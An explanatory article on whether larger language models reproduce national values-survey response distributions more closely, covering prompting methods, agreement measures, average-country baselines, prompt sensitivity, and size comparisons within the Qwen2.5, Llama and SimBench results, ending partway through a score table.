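# Do larger language models match national and community values surveys more closely?

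## Values surveys and how a language model is asked the same questions

Values surveys are large opinion polls in which people in many countries answer the same questions about religion, family, work, politics and morals. Since 2022 researchers have put these questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compared the models' answers with those of real populations. They often ask whether larger models trained on more text match those populations more closely.

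Larger models do better than smaller ones on most tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming, but it is not obvious that they also match values surveys more closely. Those tests have correct answers, whereas World Values Survey interviewers are instructed to explain to respondents that no answer is right or wrong. A values survey measures how a population divides over the options. For example, a third of American respondents call religion very important in their lives and a fifth call it not at all important. A model can learn such facts from text. But it must still answer when a user asks about religion without naming a country, and more knowledge of how Americans and Egyptians divide does not determine what that answer should be.

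### The surveys

Most of this research uses the World Values Survey (WVS), which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart founded in 1981 as an outgrowth of the European Values Study. It has since covered more than 120 societies. The seventh wave, officially fielded from 2017 to 2022, reached 97,220 people in 66 countries or territories, an average of about 1,470 in each, according to the documentation for the *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset* from GESIS, a German social science archive. National teams draw a random sample of adults living in private households and interview most of them face to face. Their target is an effective sample (the size of a simple random sample that would give the same precision) of 1,200 people in most countries, 1,000 in those with fewer than two million inhabitants, and 1,500 in large and diverse ones such as China. Teams must translate the questionnaire into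 every language that at least 15% of the population speaks, so the survey can miss speakers of less common languages. In India, the interviews took place only in Hindi.

The European Values Study, the older sister project of the WVS, interviewed 59,438 people in 36 countries in its 2017 round. The two questionnaires share a common core, and a joint file combines the surveys for 92 countries and territories. Regional barometers, including Afrobarometer, Latinobarómetro and the Asian Barometer, ask more about politics and government within one part of the world. Records of speech or daily behaviour can also show what people value, but *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) gives the usual reason for relying on surveys: such records do not yet cover many countries on a common scale, with details of each respondent.

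The sixth item of the wave 7 questionnaire asks how important religion is in the respondent's life, and the interviewer reads out four options. IHSN's *Important in life* (2024), a page in the catalogue of the International Household Survey Network, gives the American answers from 2017:

| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very important | 859 | 33.1% |
| Rather important | 616 | 23.7% |
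| Not very important | 589 | 22.7% |
| Not at all important | 516 | 19.9% |
| No answer | 16 | 0.6% |

A set of shares like this is called a response distribution. The term also applies to a model's answers, and agreement means how close the model's distribution is to the population's. These shares come from raw counts. Researchers normally exclude non-answers, and some also weight respondents so that each social group counts in proportion to its share of the population.

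The distribution of answers varies a great deal in shape. In the survey, 1,161 of 1,200 Egyptian respondents rated the importance of God in their lives as 10 on a scale of 1 to 10, according to IHSN's *Importance of God (Q164)*. That one answer comes close to describing Egypt on the question, while Americans' answers about the importance of religion are too spread out for any single answer to describe them.

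The wave 7 data are ageing. The Americans in the table answered in spring 2017, and the latest interviews, in India, date from mid-2023. Wave 8 fieldwork began in January 2024 with Canada and Thailand, and the World Values Survey (2025) announced a target of more than 80 countries for 2024 to 2026. No wave 8 data appear to be public yet. The World Values Survey website lists data files only up to wave 7, national investigators receive new data before the public does, and *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (2026), a paper from November 2026, still uses waves 6 and 7. European Values Study's *Survey 2026* dates the first fieldwork in Europe's next round to December 2025. Wave 8 answers would be a cleaner test of models, because wave 7 results have been online for years and may be in a recent model's training text.

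### What "larger" means for a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. It computes these probabilities from its parameters, adjustable numbers that start out random. Training software feeds the model passages of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make those tokens more probable. After training on trillions of tokens, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. Model size usually means the number of parameters, which ranges from tens of billions to more than a trillion in large current models.

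Training compute is the total arithmetic that training takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). For the standard design a common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text comes to about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer can therefore raise compute by adding parameters, by adding text, or both, and two models of the same size may have seen very different amounts of text in very different languages.

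This first stage produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a survey question, it may answer or it may write the next question. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, in which they train it on examples of instructions with good replies, then adjust it with feedback from people or other models. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, trace a model's opinions to both stages. Predicting text gives it a rough statistical picture of what people think, and post-training shifts that picture towards the opinions of those who supplied the feedback. An assistant's survey answers therefore depend on its post-training as well as its size and the text it was trained on, and post-training can also make those answers less varied.

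### Three tasks that studies run together

The first studies came out before ChatGPT. Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, rewrote survey questions as sentences with a blank and translated them into 13 languages. They then compared the probabilities that three multilingual models gave to opposite words such as "important" and "unimportant". The results differed between languages, but these differences only weakly matched those in the surveys. Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022), in *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, gave value-laden texts from several countries to GPT-3, a model whose training data was 93% English. For some of the texts, the values in the output shifted towards dominant American ones.

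Arora and colleagues changed the language of the prompt and checked whether the model expressed different values. Later studies have more often named a country in the prompt or given no cultural cue. A model can improve at one of these tasks without improving at the others.

Default answers are the answers a model gives when the prompt names no country or group. It is not obvious which population they should match. Where two populations disagree, moving an answer closer to one usually moves it away from the other, so a model's default answers cannot match every country, however much it learns. Developers also shape these answers deliberately, for instance by training an assistant to stay neutral on contested subjects.

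Country-prompted answers are those a model gives when told to respond as people of a named country, or to predict how they would respond. How those people respond is a matter of fact, and one would expect scale to help most on this task, provided the country appears often enough in the training text.

In the remaining task, the language of the prompt is the only cue. To match the survey answers, the model must treat Arabic or Hindi as evidence about who is asking. A model may have learned a good deal about Egypt and still give the same answer in Arabic as in English, which a developer who wants consistency across languages will consider a success. Many languages are also spoken in several countries, so a question in Spanish could come from Argentina, Colombia or Mexico.

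Liu and colleagues ran all three tasks on the same models with 144 WVS questions. They scored agreement from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical distributions. For China, three generations of OpenAI models scored as follows:

| Model | English prompt, no country | Chinese prompt, no country | English prompt, told to answer as a person from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.782 | 0.798 | 0.785 |
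| GPT-4 | 0.815 | 0.853 | 0.825 |
| GPT-5 | 0.835 | 0.860 | 0.895 |

Naming the country in the prompt made almost no difference for GPT-3.5 but a large difference for GPT-5. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, agreement with China rose by 0.05 by default and by 0.11 when the prompt named China, so a study that reported only default answers would have missed about half of the improvement. The corresponding gains for Germany were 0.08 and 0.09. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of size, because OpenAI has not published the models' parameter counts and changed much else between them.

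The wording of the country cue also matters. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 WVS questions to four models in 13 combinations of language and country. They used four prompts: the question alone in the local language; the question with a statement that the user comes from the country; an instruction to answer as a person from there; and a request to predict how such a person would answer. For each prompt, they measured how much closer the answer came to the surveyed population than the model's plain English answer had been. For GPT-5.4, using the local language alone increased the distance by 0.005. Mentioning the user's country reduced it by 0.007, role-play by 0.031 and prediction by 0.073, from 0.343 to 0.270. The gain from prediction was thus more than double that from role-play, although both count as country-prompted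 answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B also did best at prediction, although Gemini gave a usable answer to only 79% of the questions in that form. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, each of the three country prompts reduced the distance by 0.018 or 0.019.

The two studies differ on whether prompting a model in the local language helps. Wedgwood and colleagues found that it helped slightly in one model of four and hurt in the rest, while Liu and colleagues report that switching to the local language raised agreement in over 82% of 240 comparisons. Differences in design probably explain part of this. Liu and colleagues scored each answer against one country, and in many comparisons they added the local language to a prompt that already named the country. Wedgwood and colleagues gave the language as the only cue and scored the answer against everyone the WVS had interviewed in that language, in any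 country. Using the local language seems more useful in addition to naming the country than in place of it.

### Reading a response distribution from a model

A population gives a distribution of answers because it has many members, but a model is one system, so researchers have to decide what will stand in for the many respondents. They must also decide which questions to ask. Wedgwood and colleagues left out items about the respondent's own health, life satisfaction or neighbourhood, which make little sense for a machine. Zhao, Mondal and colleagues (2024) kept 239 questions in *WORLDVALUESBENCH*, a test set built from WVS wave 7, more than twice as many as Wedgwood and colleagues. The wording also differs, because WVS interviewers must read each question exactly as printed, whereas Zhao and colleagues merged each question with its instructions into a single sentence that asks for a number.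 Two studies that both report agreement with the WVS may therefore have asked different questions in different words.

The most direct method uses the model's probability for each answer option. The researcher numbers the options, ends the prompt where the answer should begin, and records the probability that the model assigns to each number as the next token. If four options receive 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, with the rest spread over irrelevant tokens, dividing each by their sum, 0.80, gives a distribution of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 12.5%. The method takes little compute and works on base models, but many commercial services do not provide the probabilities. Liu and colleagues also object that the probabilities are badly calibrated, meaning that they do not correspond well to real frequencies.

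Repeated sampling doesn't require access to the model's internals. The researcher asks the same question many times, with random word choice switched on, and counts the answers. This takes more computation and adds chance error. With 100 repetitions, a share of about one third has a standard error of nearly five percentage points. In a variant, Zhao and colleagues made a separate call for each of many described respondents, giving the person's country, education and whether they lived in a town or the countryside. The variation in answers then comes partly from differences among the people described, so even a model that always gives the same answer for the same person can produce varied results.

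Some studies, including the one by Wedgwood and colleagues, take only one answer per prompt and compare it with the whole human distribution. This limits how well a model can score. On the American religion question, even the best single answer, "rather important", is on average 0.32 of the scale's length away from people's answers. A distance of that size can therefore come from the method as much as from the model.

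A third approach is to ask the model directly for the distribution of answers. Liu and colleagues had their models state a percentage for each option, citing an earlier comparison by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto in which this worked better than option probabilities or a sequence of sampled answers. The method suits country-prompted answers, where the model is already estimating how a population would respond. Default answers are harder to interpret, because a model asked for percentages without a country may be estimating the views of people in general rather than giving the position it would take in conversation.

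The imagined survey is a middle option between sampling and stated percentages. The researcher prompts the model to imagine ten people, with or without naming a country, and write down each one's answer, then counts the results. Because all ten answers are in one reply, the model can base later answers on earlier ones and spread them out, which it cannot do across separate calls. The scale is coarse because ten people yield shares only in steps of ten percentage points. The closest they can come to the American distribution is three, three, two and two.

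How a model is asked to answer affects comparisons between small and large models. A small model may fail to state four percentages that add up to 100, or to keep track of ten imaginary respondents, even if it can otherwise estimate the population's views fairly well. Some of the improvement that a study finds in larger models may therefore come from following the instructions better.

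## Scoring agreement: measures, baselines and noise

Researchers score agreement by comparing a model's response distribution with a population's. They use several formulas, and on most of them a model can score well for a country without having learned anything that sets that country apart. Chance and the wording of the prompt also affect the score. When larger models score higher, better knowledge of particular countries is therefore only one possible reason.

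### Measures of agreement

Liu and colleagues score agreement as one minus the normalised Wasserstein distance, a measure for questions with ordered options. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest amount of moving that would turn one distribution into the other. It multiplies the share of respondents who would have to change their answer by the number of steps they would have to move. If 10% of respondents move from "very important" to "rather important", the distance is 0.1. If they move to "not at all important", three steps away, it is 0.3. For two distributions P and Q over n ordered options,

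W(P, Q) = |F_P(1) − F_Q(1)| + |F_P(2) − F_Q(2)| + … + |F_P(n − 1) − F_Q(n − 1)|,

where F_P(k) is the share of P that falls on the first k options. The distance cannot exceed n − 1, so

agreement = 1 − W(P, Q) / (n − 1)

runs from 0 to 1. Researchers then average it over all the questions.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence ignores the order of the options. For a population P and a model Q it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(k) × log [P(k) / Q(k)],

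summed over the options k. It is zero when the distributions are identical and has no upper limit. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses it as the main measure because it rises steeply when a model gives almost no probability to a minority answer that many people choose. If 20% of a population picks an option and the model gives it 1%, that option alone adds 0.60 (in natural logarithms). It matters which distribution comes first. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, put the model first. In that form the same omission adds nothing, and the divergence is large when a model favours answers that few people give.

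Other researchers compare average answers. They take the model's mean answer to each question, x_q, and the population's, y_q, and correlate the two lists:

r = Σ (x_q − x̄)(y_q − ȳ) / √[Σ (x_q − x̄)² × Σ (y_q − ȳ)²].

The result is 1 when the two sets of means rise and fall together from question to question, and about 0 when they are unrelated. A model can reach 1 even if all its answers are too high by the same amount, and the spread of opinion within the population doesn't affect the result. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, use a version of this with the imagined survey. For each topic, they compute the share in favour among a population and among the model's imagined respondents, then correlate the two rankings of topics. The model's share leaves out imagined respondents who take no side, so if seven are for, one is against and two take no side, the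 share is 7/8.

The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Liu and colleagues compared their measure with mean absolute error and a symmetric variant of KL divergence, and found correlations between 0.86 and 0.94. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) found much less agreement between KL divergence and the mean squared difference from the population's average answers. The two correlated at 0.47 across all the models, languages and countries tested, but at 0.83 for Mistral 7B and 0.28 for LLaMA 3 8B.

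### The average-country baseline

Suppose that in country A, 70% of people choose the first of four ordered options, 20% the second, 8% the third and 2% the fourth. In country B, the shares are 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%. A model gives the average of the two, 45%, 25%, 19% and 11%, whichever country the prompt names. Its share for the first option differs from A's by 0.25, its combined share for the first two by 0.20, and its combined share for the first three by 0.09. These differences add up to a distance of 0.54. Dividing by 3 gives 0.18, so agreement with A is 0.82. The differences from B are the same, so agreement with B is also 0.82. The table shows what this answer and two others would score if a model gave them for both countries.

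| Answer given for both countries | Agreement with A | Agreement with B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of A and B (45/25/19/11) | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Uniform guess (25/25/25/25) | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Country A's true answers (70/20/8/2) | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.82 |

Each of these answers scores at least 0.80 on average, though none requires knowing how A and B differ. The uniform guess requires no knowledge of people, and it looks like an excellent model of B and a poor one of A only because B's opinions are evenly divided. The last row describes a model that treats everyone as a citizen of A. Its mean is the same as the neutral compromise's, so someone who saw only the mean could not tell the two apart.

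In this example, knowing how A and B differ can raise a model's score from 0.82 to 1. A model whose answers were halfway between the average and each country's true answers would score 0.91 on both. Below 0.82, a model can improve just by learning how people in general respond, for instance that nearly everyone calls family important. A rise from 0.70 to 0.80 may therefore show that a model knows more about people in general without knowing more about any particular country.

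The average-country baseline is the agreement a model would reach by giving every country the pooled human answer. Liu and colleagues computed it for the countries of WVS wave 7 and compared it with the agreement reached by eight models' default answers. Three of them, Aya-23-35B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3, did not beat the baseline for any country. The others beat it for only a few, such as the United States and Canada. GPT-5 had the highest average agreement, 0.862, which is less impressive given how well the pooled answer does.

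The baseline also changes which countries seem well represented. DeepSeek-R1 scored close to 0.90 with the United States and Chile, and under 0.79 with Egypt and Myanmar. Slovakia and Mongolia were also among its best countries, even though both produce little text. But the pooled human answer is even closer to Slovakia, Mongolia and Chile than DeepSeek-R1 is, so the model's high scores there don't require special knowledge of them. Liu and colleagues found that, across models, agreement is higher with countries that are closer to the average.

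The average across countries is a demanding baseline for default answers, because it is close to the best compromise that a single set of answers can reach. Liu and colleagues treat it as a plausible goal for such answers. It is a minimum for country-prompted answers, since a model that falls short of it would have scored better by giving the average answers for every country.

Correlations have the same weakness. Rystrøm and colleagues correlated the national profiles in their study with one another, and most correlations fell between 0.7 and 0.95. These countries differ sharply on some topics: about 8% of Danes oppose abortion, against close to 40% of Americans. But most of the variation in a profile comes from differences between topics, and the countries share those differences. A model that gave Danish answers when it should have given American ones could still correlate highly with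 the United States. The best models reached about 0.7, so they resembled their target populations no more closely than most of these countries resemble each other.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a US census questionnaire, to 43 models and recorded the probability of each answer letter. Models tended to favour the letter A whatever it stood for, so the researchers averaged each model's answers over many orderings of the options. Base models then gave nearly uniform distributions on every question. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were closer to the census than to a uniform guess on only 6 of the 25 questions. As a result, each model seemed most aligned with the groups whose opinions were most evenly divided. The same pattern appeared in questions from the WVS and the Pew Research Center covering 60 national populations.

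Before the correction, the larger base models also gave more varied answers than the smaller ones. Randomizing the order of the options removed this difference, which arose because the smaller models had a stronger bias toward particular letters. The finding doesn't carry over directly to current models that state percentages, because the models tested are mostly older and reading letter probabilities suits assistants badly. But it does show that a fault in the method can produce a smooth trend with size.

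### Scores that allow for easy answers

Some researchers build a baseline into the score itself. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, collected 20 datasets of human answers, including Afrobarometer and other opinion surveys, with participants from more than 130 countries. They use the total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, and compare a model's prediction Q with a uniform guess U:

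S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)).

A score of 100 means a perfect match with the human distribution P, 0 means no better than a uniform guess, and a negative score means worse than one. The best of the 45 models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten scored below zero. All the models date from early 2025 or before. A score of 40.8 looks much worse than an agreement of 0.86, but both describe models that have learned a good deal and still miss much.

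The formula is undefined when people are evenly divided, because the denominator is then zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide by the average distance between human answers and a uniform guess over the whole dataset. In the example, the question-by-question formula would give the average answer a score of 44 for country A and −150 for country B, even though it is equally far from both. With the shared denominator, the average answer scores 9 for each country. This is above zero because the baseline is a uniform guess, not the average country. A positive SimBench score therefore shows that a model's predictions contain some information about people, though not necessarily about the group in question.

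Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, propose a correction that does use the average country. They asked ten models to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries, using the Values Survey Module, a 24-item questionnaire by the psychologist Geert Hofstede that yields scores on six dimensions such as individualism. Whatever country the prompt named, the models' answers stayed close to a moderate global average. Countries near that average then appeared well represented by accident. On raw distance India came out best, which Sukiennik and colleagues put down to its position near the middle. Their deviation ratio is

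deviation ratio = [(1/6) × Σ |G_d − Ḡ_d|] / D,

where G_d is the country's true score on dimension d, Ḡ_d is the average of all countries on that dimension, and D is the model's distance from the country's true scores, averaged over three runs. The numerator is thus the country's distance from the average country.

If D is measured over the same six dimensions, a model that gives the global average for every country has a ratio of exactly 1, so a ratio above 1 means the model did better than that baseline. The United States scored 1.99, followed by Germany at 1.13, Japan at 1.03, and India and Spain at 1.02. The other 15 countries scored below 1, down to 0.59 for Bangladesh. On this reading, naming the country produced answers further from the truth than the global average for those 15 countries.

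The ratio is also biased in favor of countries far from the average. A model with an error of 10 points for every country would get a ratio of 2 for a country 20 points from the average and 0.5 for a country 5 points from it, so it would seem to match the more distinctive country better.

Another way around the problem is to score the differences between countries rather than the answers themselves. For each of the 903 pairs among 43 countries, *The Culture Within* (2026) measures how far apart the two countries are in WVS wave 7 and in a model's internal representations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A model that treated all countries alike would get no credit, because all its distances would be zero. The correlations between the two sets of distances ranged from 0.28 to 0.54, depending on the model and the layer the representations came from. The baseline is physical distance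 between countries, which on its own correlates with the survey distances at 0.25. But a model may represent two countries differently and still answer a survey question the same way for both, so this measure cannot replace a comparison of answers.

### Prompt sensitivity and random variation

A person who calls religion very important will usually say so again if the interviewer reads the options in reverse, but models are less consistent. Prompt sensitivity is how much a model's answers change when the wording or layout of the prompt changes but its meaning does not. Answers also vary between runs of an identical prompt when the model chooses words partly at random.

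Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They used 180 questions from the WVS and Pew surveys, with human answers from 15 countries. In one experiment they reversed the order of the options, and in another they asked for the text of the answer instead of its number. The shifts caused by these format changes were often larger than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reversing the options could therefore move a model's answers further than the typical gap between a country and the international average.

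When the models were then told to answer as people from particular countries, their answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. The ratio fell to 1.94 with prompts that an automated optimiser had tuned on half of the questions. By this measure, the answers of a randomly chosen foreign country predict a population's answers better than a model prompted to imitate that population does. Part of the gap probably comes from comparing a model's single answers with national averages.

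A case study in the same paper shows how leaving out a neutral option can change a result. Earlier work had reported that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues had the model compare lives from 11 countries on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, and it again favoured some countries. When they added a midpoint for "no preference", the model chose it in every comparison.

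Libovický examined how researchers collect the answers. He put 143 WVS questions in English, German and Czech to four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and compared the results with data from six countries. He varied two things: whether the model gave only a number or reasoned step by step first, and whether it always produced the most probable next token or sampled at random. For Mistral 7B, the mean squared difference from American answers was:

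| | Most probable token | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 0.094 | 0.041 |
| Reasoning first | 0.188 | 0.022 |

Among the human populations he compared, the same measure was 0.009 between the United States and Britain and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. So the same model can be about as close to the United States as another Western country is, or much further from it than Iran is from Germany. Sampling brought all four models closer to the survey in nearly every setting. He found that the mean squared difference becomes stable at about 100 samples per question, and the KL divergence at several hundred. Most of the earlier studies he reviewed used one to ten.

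Libovický also checked whether models' answers to different questions are related in the same way as people's. Someone who wants religion to have a larger role in society, for example, may be more likely to hold traditional views of the family. He computed the correlations between all pairs of questions, across respondents for each country and across runs for each model, and measured how far apart these sets of correlations were. Human populations were between 0.64 and 0.95 from each other, and models were between 1.1 and 2.1 from human populations. Mistral's best setting in the table scored 1.62, and its answers were much more strongly correlated than those of real respondents. A model can therefore match a population on each question even if its simulated individuals are unlike the people in that population.

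Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put a number on how much of a result is noise. They asked 12 models ten values questions in 30 phrasings, which combined three tones of voice with ten descriptions of the respondent, and repeated one phrasing ten times. For each model and question they computed

noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture,

where σ_seed is the standard deviation across repeats, σ_prompt the standard deviation across phrasings, and σ_culture the standard deviation between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the 117 usable cases, or 42%. In those cases a model varied more with itself than the models varied from one another. A change of tone alone moved one model by 2.4 units on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, a chart that places countries by two summary scores, and this is comparable to the distance between actual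 countries. The signal in this ratio is the difference between models, not between countries, so it shows how well a study can tell models apart and not how well they match a population.

Small changes to the questionnaire's wording also affected the results. Nguyen and Ahmad asked about "the role of God" because one model had refused the original wording, and the question became the noisiest of the ten. Its median ratio fell from 1.45 to 0.95 when they went back to asking how important God is. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) cites a comparison by Shen and colleagues in which three ways of reading a model's answers (option probabilities, the probabilities of whole sequences and free text) were all sensitive to small changes in the input.

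### Why steadier answers can raise a score

Noise can bias a comparison between models as well as make it less precise. If larger models give more consistent answers, their scores can rise even when the positions behind those answers stay the same.

Self-consistency is how consistently a model takes the same stance when asked about a topic again in different words. Rystrøm and colleagues measure it as the correlation between a model's repeated answers on the same topics, adjusted for errors in classifying the answers. A value of 1 means perfect repetition and 0 means random answers. Repeated samples from the human survey data scored between 0.66 and 0.84, and the models generally scored below this range.

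Random variation pulls a correlation towards zero. Leaving aside the survey's own sampling error, the standard approximation is

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(self-consistency).

If a model's underlying positions correlate with a country's at 0.8 and its self-consistency is 0.4, the observed correlation will be about 0.51. If a later version has the same positions but a self-consistency of 0.8, the observed correlation rises to about 0.72, even though what the model has learned about the country hasn't changed. For this reason, Rystrøm and colleagues control for self-consistency in their regression, where it has a strong positive association with measured agreement.

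The mean squared difference behaves similarly when researchers score single answers. Its expected value is the squared gap between the model's average answer and the population's, plus the variance of the model's answers. If the gap and the standard deviation are both 0.2, the total is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Halving the standard deviation lowers the total to 0.05. Averaging many answers before the comparison removes most of the variance's contribution.

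With measures that compare whole distributions, answering more consistently can lower a model's score. If repeated runs stand in for respondents, the simulated disagreement comes from variation between runs. In the earlier example, a model that always picked the second option would score 0.70 for country B, while one that answered completely at random would score 0.97. Noise can therefore raise or lower a score, depending on the measure and on how divided the population is.

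Larger models aren't necessarily steadier. Liu and colleagues checked whether models took the same side on related questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so only half the time on religion and democracy, while the other models always did. Some of the improvement since GPT-3.5 may therefore be a gain in coherence. But Nguyen and Ahmad found that GPT-4o was noisier than the cheaper GPT-4o mini, with a ratio above 1 on six of ten questions, compared with two for GPT-4o mini. The steadiest model, Qwen2.5-3B, has only 3 billion parameters. Its ratio never exceeded 1, yet its position was beyond the edge of the plotted map of 88 countries, so a model can be very consistent without resembling any population.

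### The case for survey tests

Researchers who use survey tests accept that single answers are unstable but argue that totals over many answers are stable. Rystrøm and colleagues reply directly to Khan and colleagues. They collect 300 responses for each combination of model and language, vary the prompts widely, compare overall distributions instead of individual answers, and control for self-consistency. Random errors partly cancel in such totals, but a bias that affects every prompt in the same direction does not, so this approach works only if the prompts really are varied.

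Liu and colleagues tested directly whether the country scores depend on details of the prompt. They shuffled the answer options, reduced the number of worked examples from five to three, and changed the percentages in those examples. After each change, the new country scores correlated with the old ones at above 0.96. This is good evidence that the ranking of countries does not depend on such details, but weaker evidence that the models' answers are tailored to each country. A model that gave one fixed set of answers would also produce the same ranking every time, with the countries closest to those answers at the top.

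Some broad findings have also held up when the method changed. Nguyen and Ahmad could place ten of their models on the cultural map, and under neutral wording all ten fell in the half associated with self-expression, as GPT models had in an earlier study of a different set of models. They doubt the exact coordinates but not the general direction. Khan and colleagues see serious limitations in survey tests but similarly concede that their results do not show the tests are fundamentally invalid.

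The defence is strongest for large and repeated differences, such as the gap between models' agreement with the United States and with Egypt. It is weaker for small differences between two models. For example, GPT-5's default agreement with China was 0.02 better than GPT-4's. The checks by Liu and colleagues compare the pattern of scores across countries, so they would not reveal a shift that raised or lowered all of a model's scores together. They therefore cannot show whether a gain of that size would hold under a different prompt.

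## Model size: comparisons by number of parameters

Developers often release a language model in several sizes at once. The models in such a family share a design, much of their training text and a similar post-training recipe, so they differ mainly in number of parameters and training compute. Models from different families also differ in training text and its languages, post-training and release date, which makes comparisons between them harder to interpret. Within families, larger models usually match surveys more closely, although much of the gain comes below about 14 billion parameters. Across families the relationship is weaker, and small models sometimes match surveys more closely than much larger ones.

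### Llama 2 and Yi

Kim and Baek (2024) made an early comparison of model sizes in *Exploring Large Language Models on Cross-Cultural Values in Connection with Training Methodology*. They put 209 WVS questions to open models with 1.3 to 70 billion parameters, named one of 55 countries at the end of each prompt, and computed the probability of every answer option. They then spaced the options evenly between −1 and 1, calculated the model's mean answer and the country's mean answer to each question, and correlated the two sets of means across questions.

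The correlation with the survey rose with model size in Meta's Llama-2-Chat family, which has models with 7 billion (7B), 13B and 70B parameters. In Yi-Chat, from the Chinese company 01.AI, it was also higher for the 34B model than for the 6B model. More training text cannot explain these gains, because every Llama 2 model was trained on 2 trillion tokens and every Yi model on 3 trillion. But the pattern depended on post-training. The base versions of Llama 2 13B and 70B, which had not been post-trained, both had low correlations.

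Microsoft's phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, unexpectedly scored above the larger Llama 3 8B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Kim and Baek attribute this to its synthetic training data, which they guess came from larger models, though Microsoft had not disclosed the details. Their result on model size is also limited by their measure, because a correlation of average answers can rise without a model reproducing the differences between countries more accurately.

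### Qwen2.5 on the World Values Survey

Liu and colleagues ran their 144 WVS questions on six sizes of Qwen2.5, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba, in its post-trained versions. They report that agreement rose clearly with size across the surveyed countries, with the 1.5B model as the one exception. For China and Germany, the English prompts gave these scores:

| Parameters | China, no country named | China, country named | Germany, no country named | Germany, country named |
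|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.719 | 0.721 | 0.736 | 0.742 |
| 1.5B | 0.757 | 0.763 | 0.768 | 0.776 |
| 3B | 0.761 | 0.757 | 0.740 | 0.742 |
| 7B | 0.796 | 0.799 | 0.823 | 0.824 |
| 14B | 0.816 | 0.825 | 0.860 | 0.867 |
| 72B | 0.827 | 0.832 | 0.854 | 0.860 |

Default agreement rose by 0.096 for China and 0.124 for Germany between the 0.5B and 14B models. From 14B to 72B, a roughly fivefold increase in parameters, agreement with China rose by only 0.012 and agreement with Germany fell by 0.006. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. When Liu and colleagues tested different prompts on the 72B model, even a 0.032 gain in agreement with China was not statistically significant.

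Naming the country changed the Qwen models' scores by less than 0.01 at every size. Adding the word "China" helped the 72B model about as little as the 0.5B model, whereas it raised GPT-5's score by 0.060. The larger Qwen models were therefore better at predicting how people in general answer, but there was little sign in these English prompts that they used what they knew about a particular country.

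That would also help to explain why the scores level off. The 72B model's default agreement with Germany was within 0.02 of the average-country baseline, so only knowledge specific to Germany could raise it much further. When the prompt both named Germany and was in German, agreement rose from 0.855 for the 14B model to 0.890 for the 72B model. With the equivalent Chinese prompts, agreement barely rose, from 0.859 to 0.863. So the scores at the top of the table level off partly because the prompts were in English, at least for Germany.

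The steep rise among the smallest models may also have more than one cause. Each prompt included five worked examples with arbitrary percentages and an instruction to copy only their format. A small model that also copied the percentages would score badly whatever it had learned about people. Liu and colleagues checked how sensitive the results were to these examples, but report the check only for the largest Qwen model.

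### SimBench

Hu and colleagues tested more model families and a wider range of sizes, from 0.5B to 405B parameters. Their SimBench score averages results on two sets of questions. For the first, they took up to 500 questions from each of the 20 datasets and asked models how that dataset's participants as a whole responded. For the second, they used five large opinion surveys, including Afrobarometer and Latinobarómetro, and asked about narrower groups, such as people aged 30 to 49. They favoured questions on which such groups differ.

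SimBench is broader than a values survey, since some of its datasets cover gambles, moral dilemmas or how funny people find a joke. The leading models did best on ordinary survey questions about opinions and attitudes, though. All prompts are in English and describe the group, so the task resembles country-prompted answers more than default ones. Hu and colleagues took base models' answers from the probabilities they gave the option letters, and asked post-trained models to state percentages. Scores below 0 are worse than a uniform guess.

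| Family | Version | Scores by size |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Post-trained | 3B: −12.0; 7B: 6.4; 14B: 20.8; 32B: 23.8; 72B: 27.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | Post-trained | 8B: −0.2; 70B: 16.6; 405B: 28.4 |
| Gemma 3 | Post-trained | 4B: −1.9; 12B: 18.6; 27B: 18.3 |
| OLMo 2 | Post-trained | 7B: −21.4; 13B: 9.6; 32B: 18.3 |
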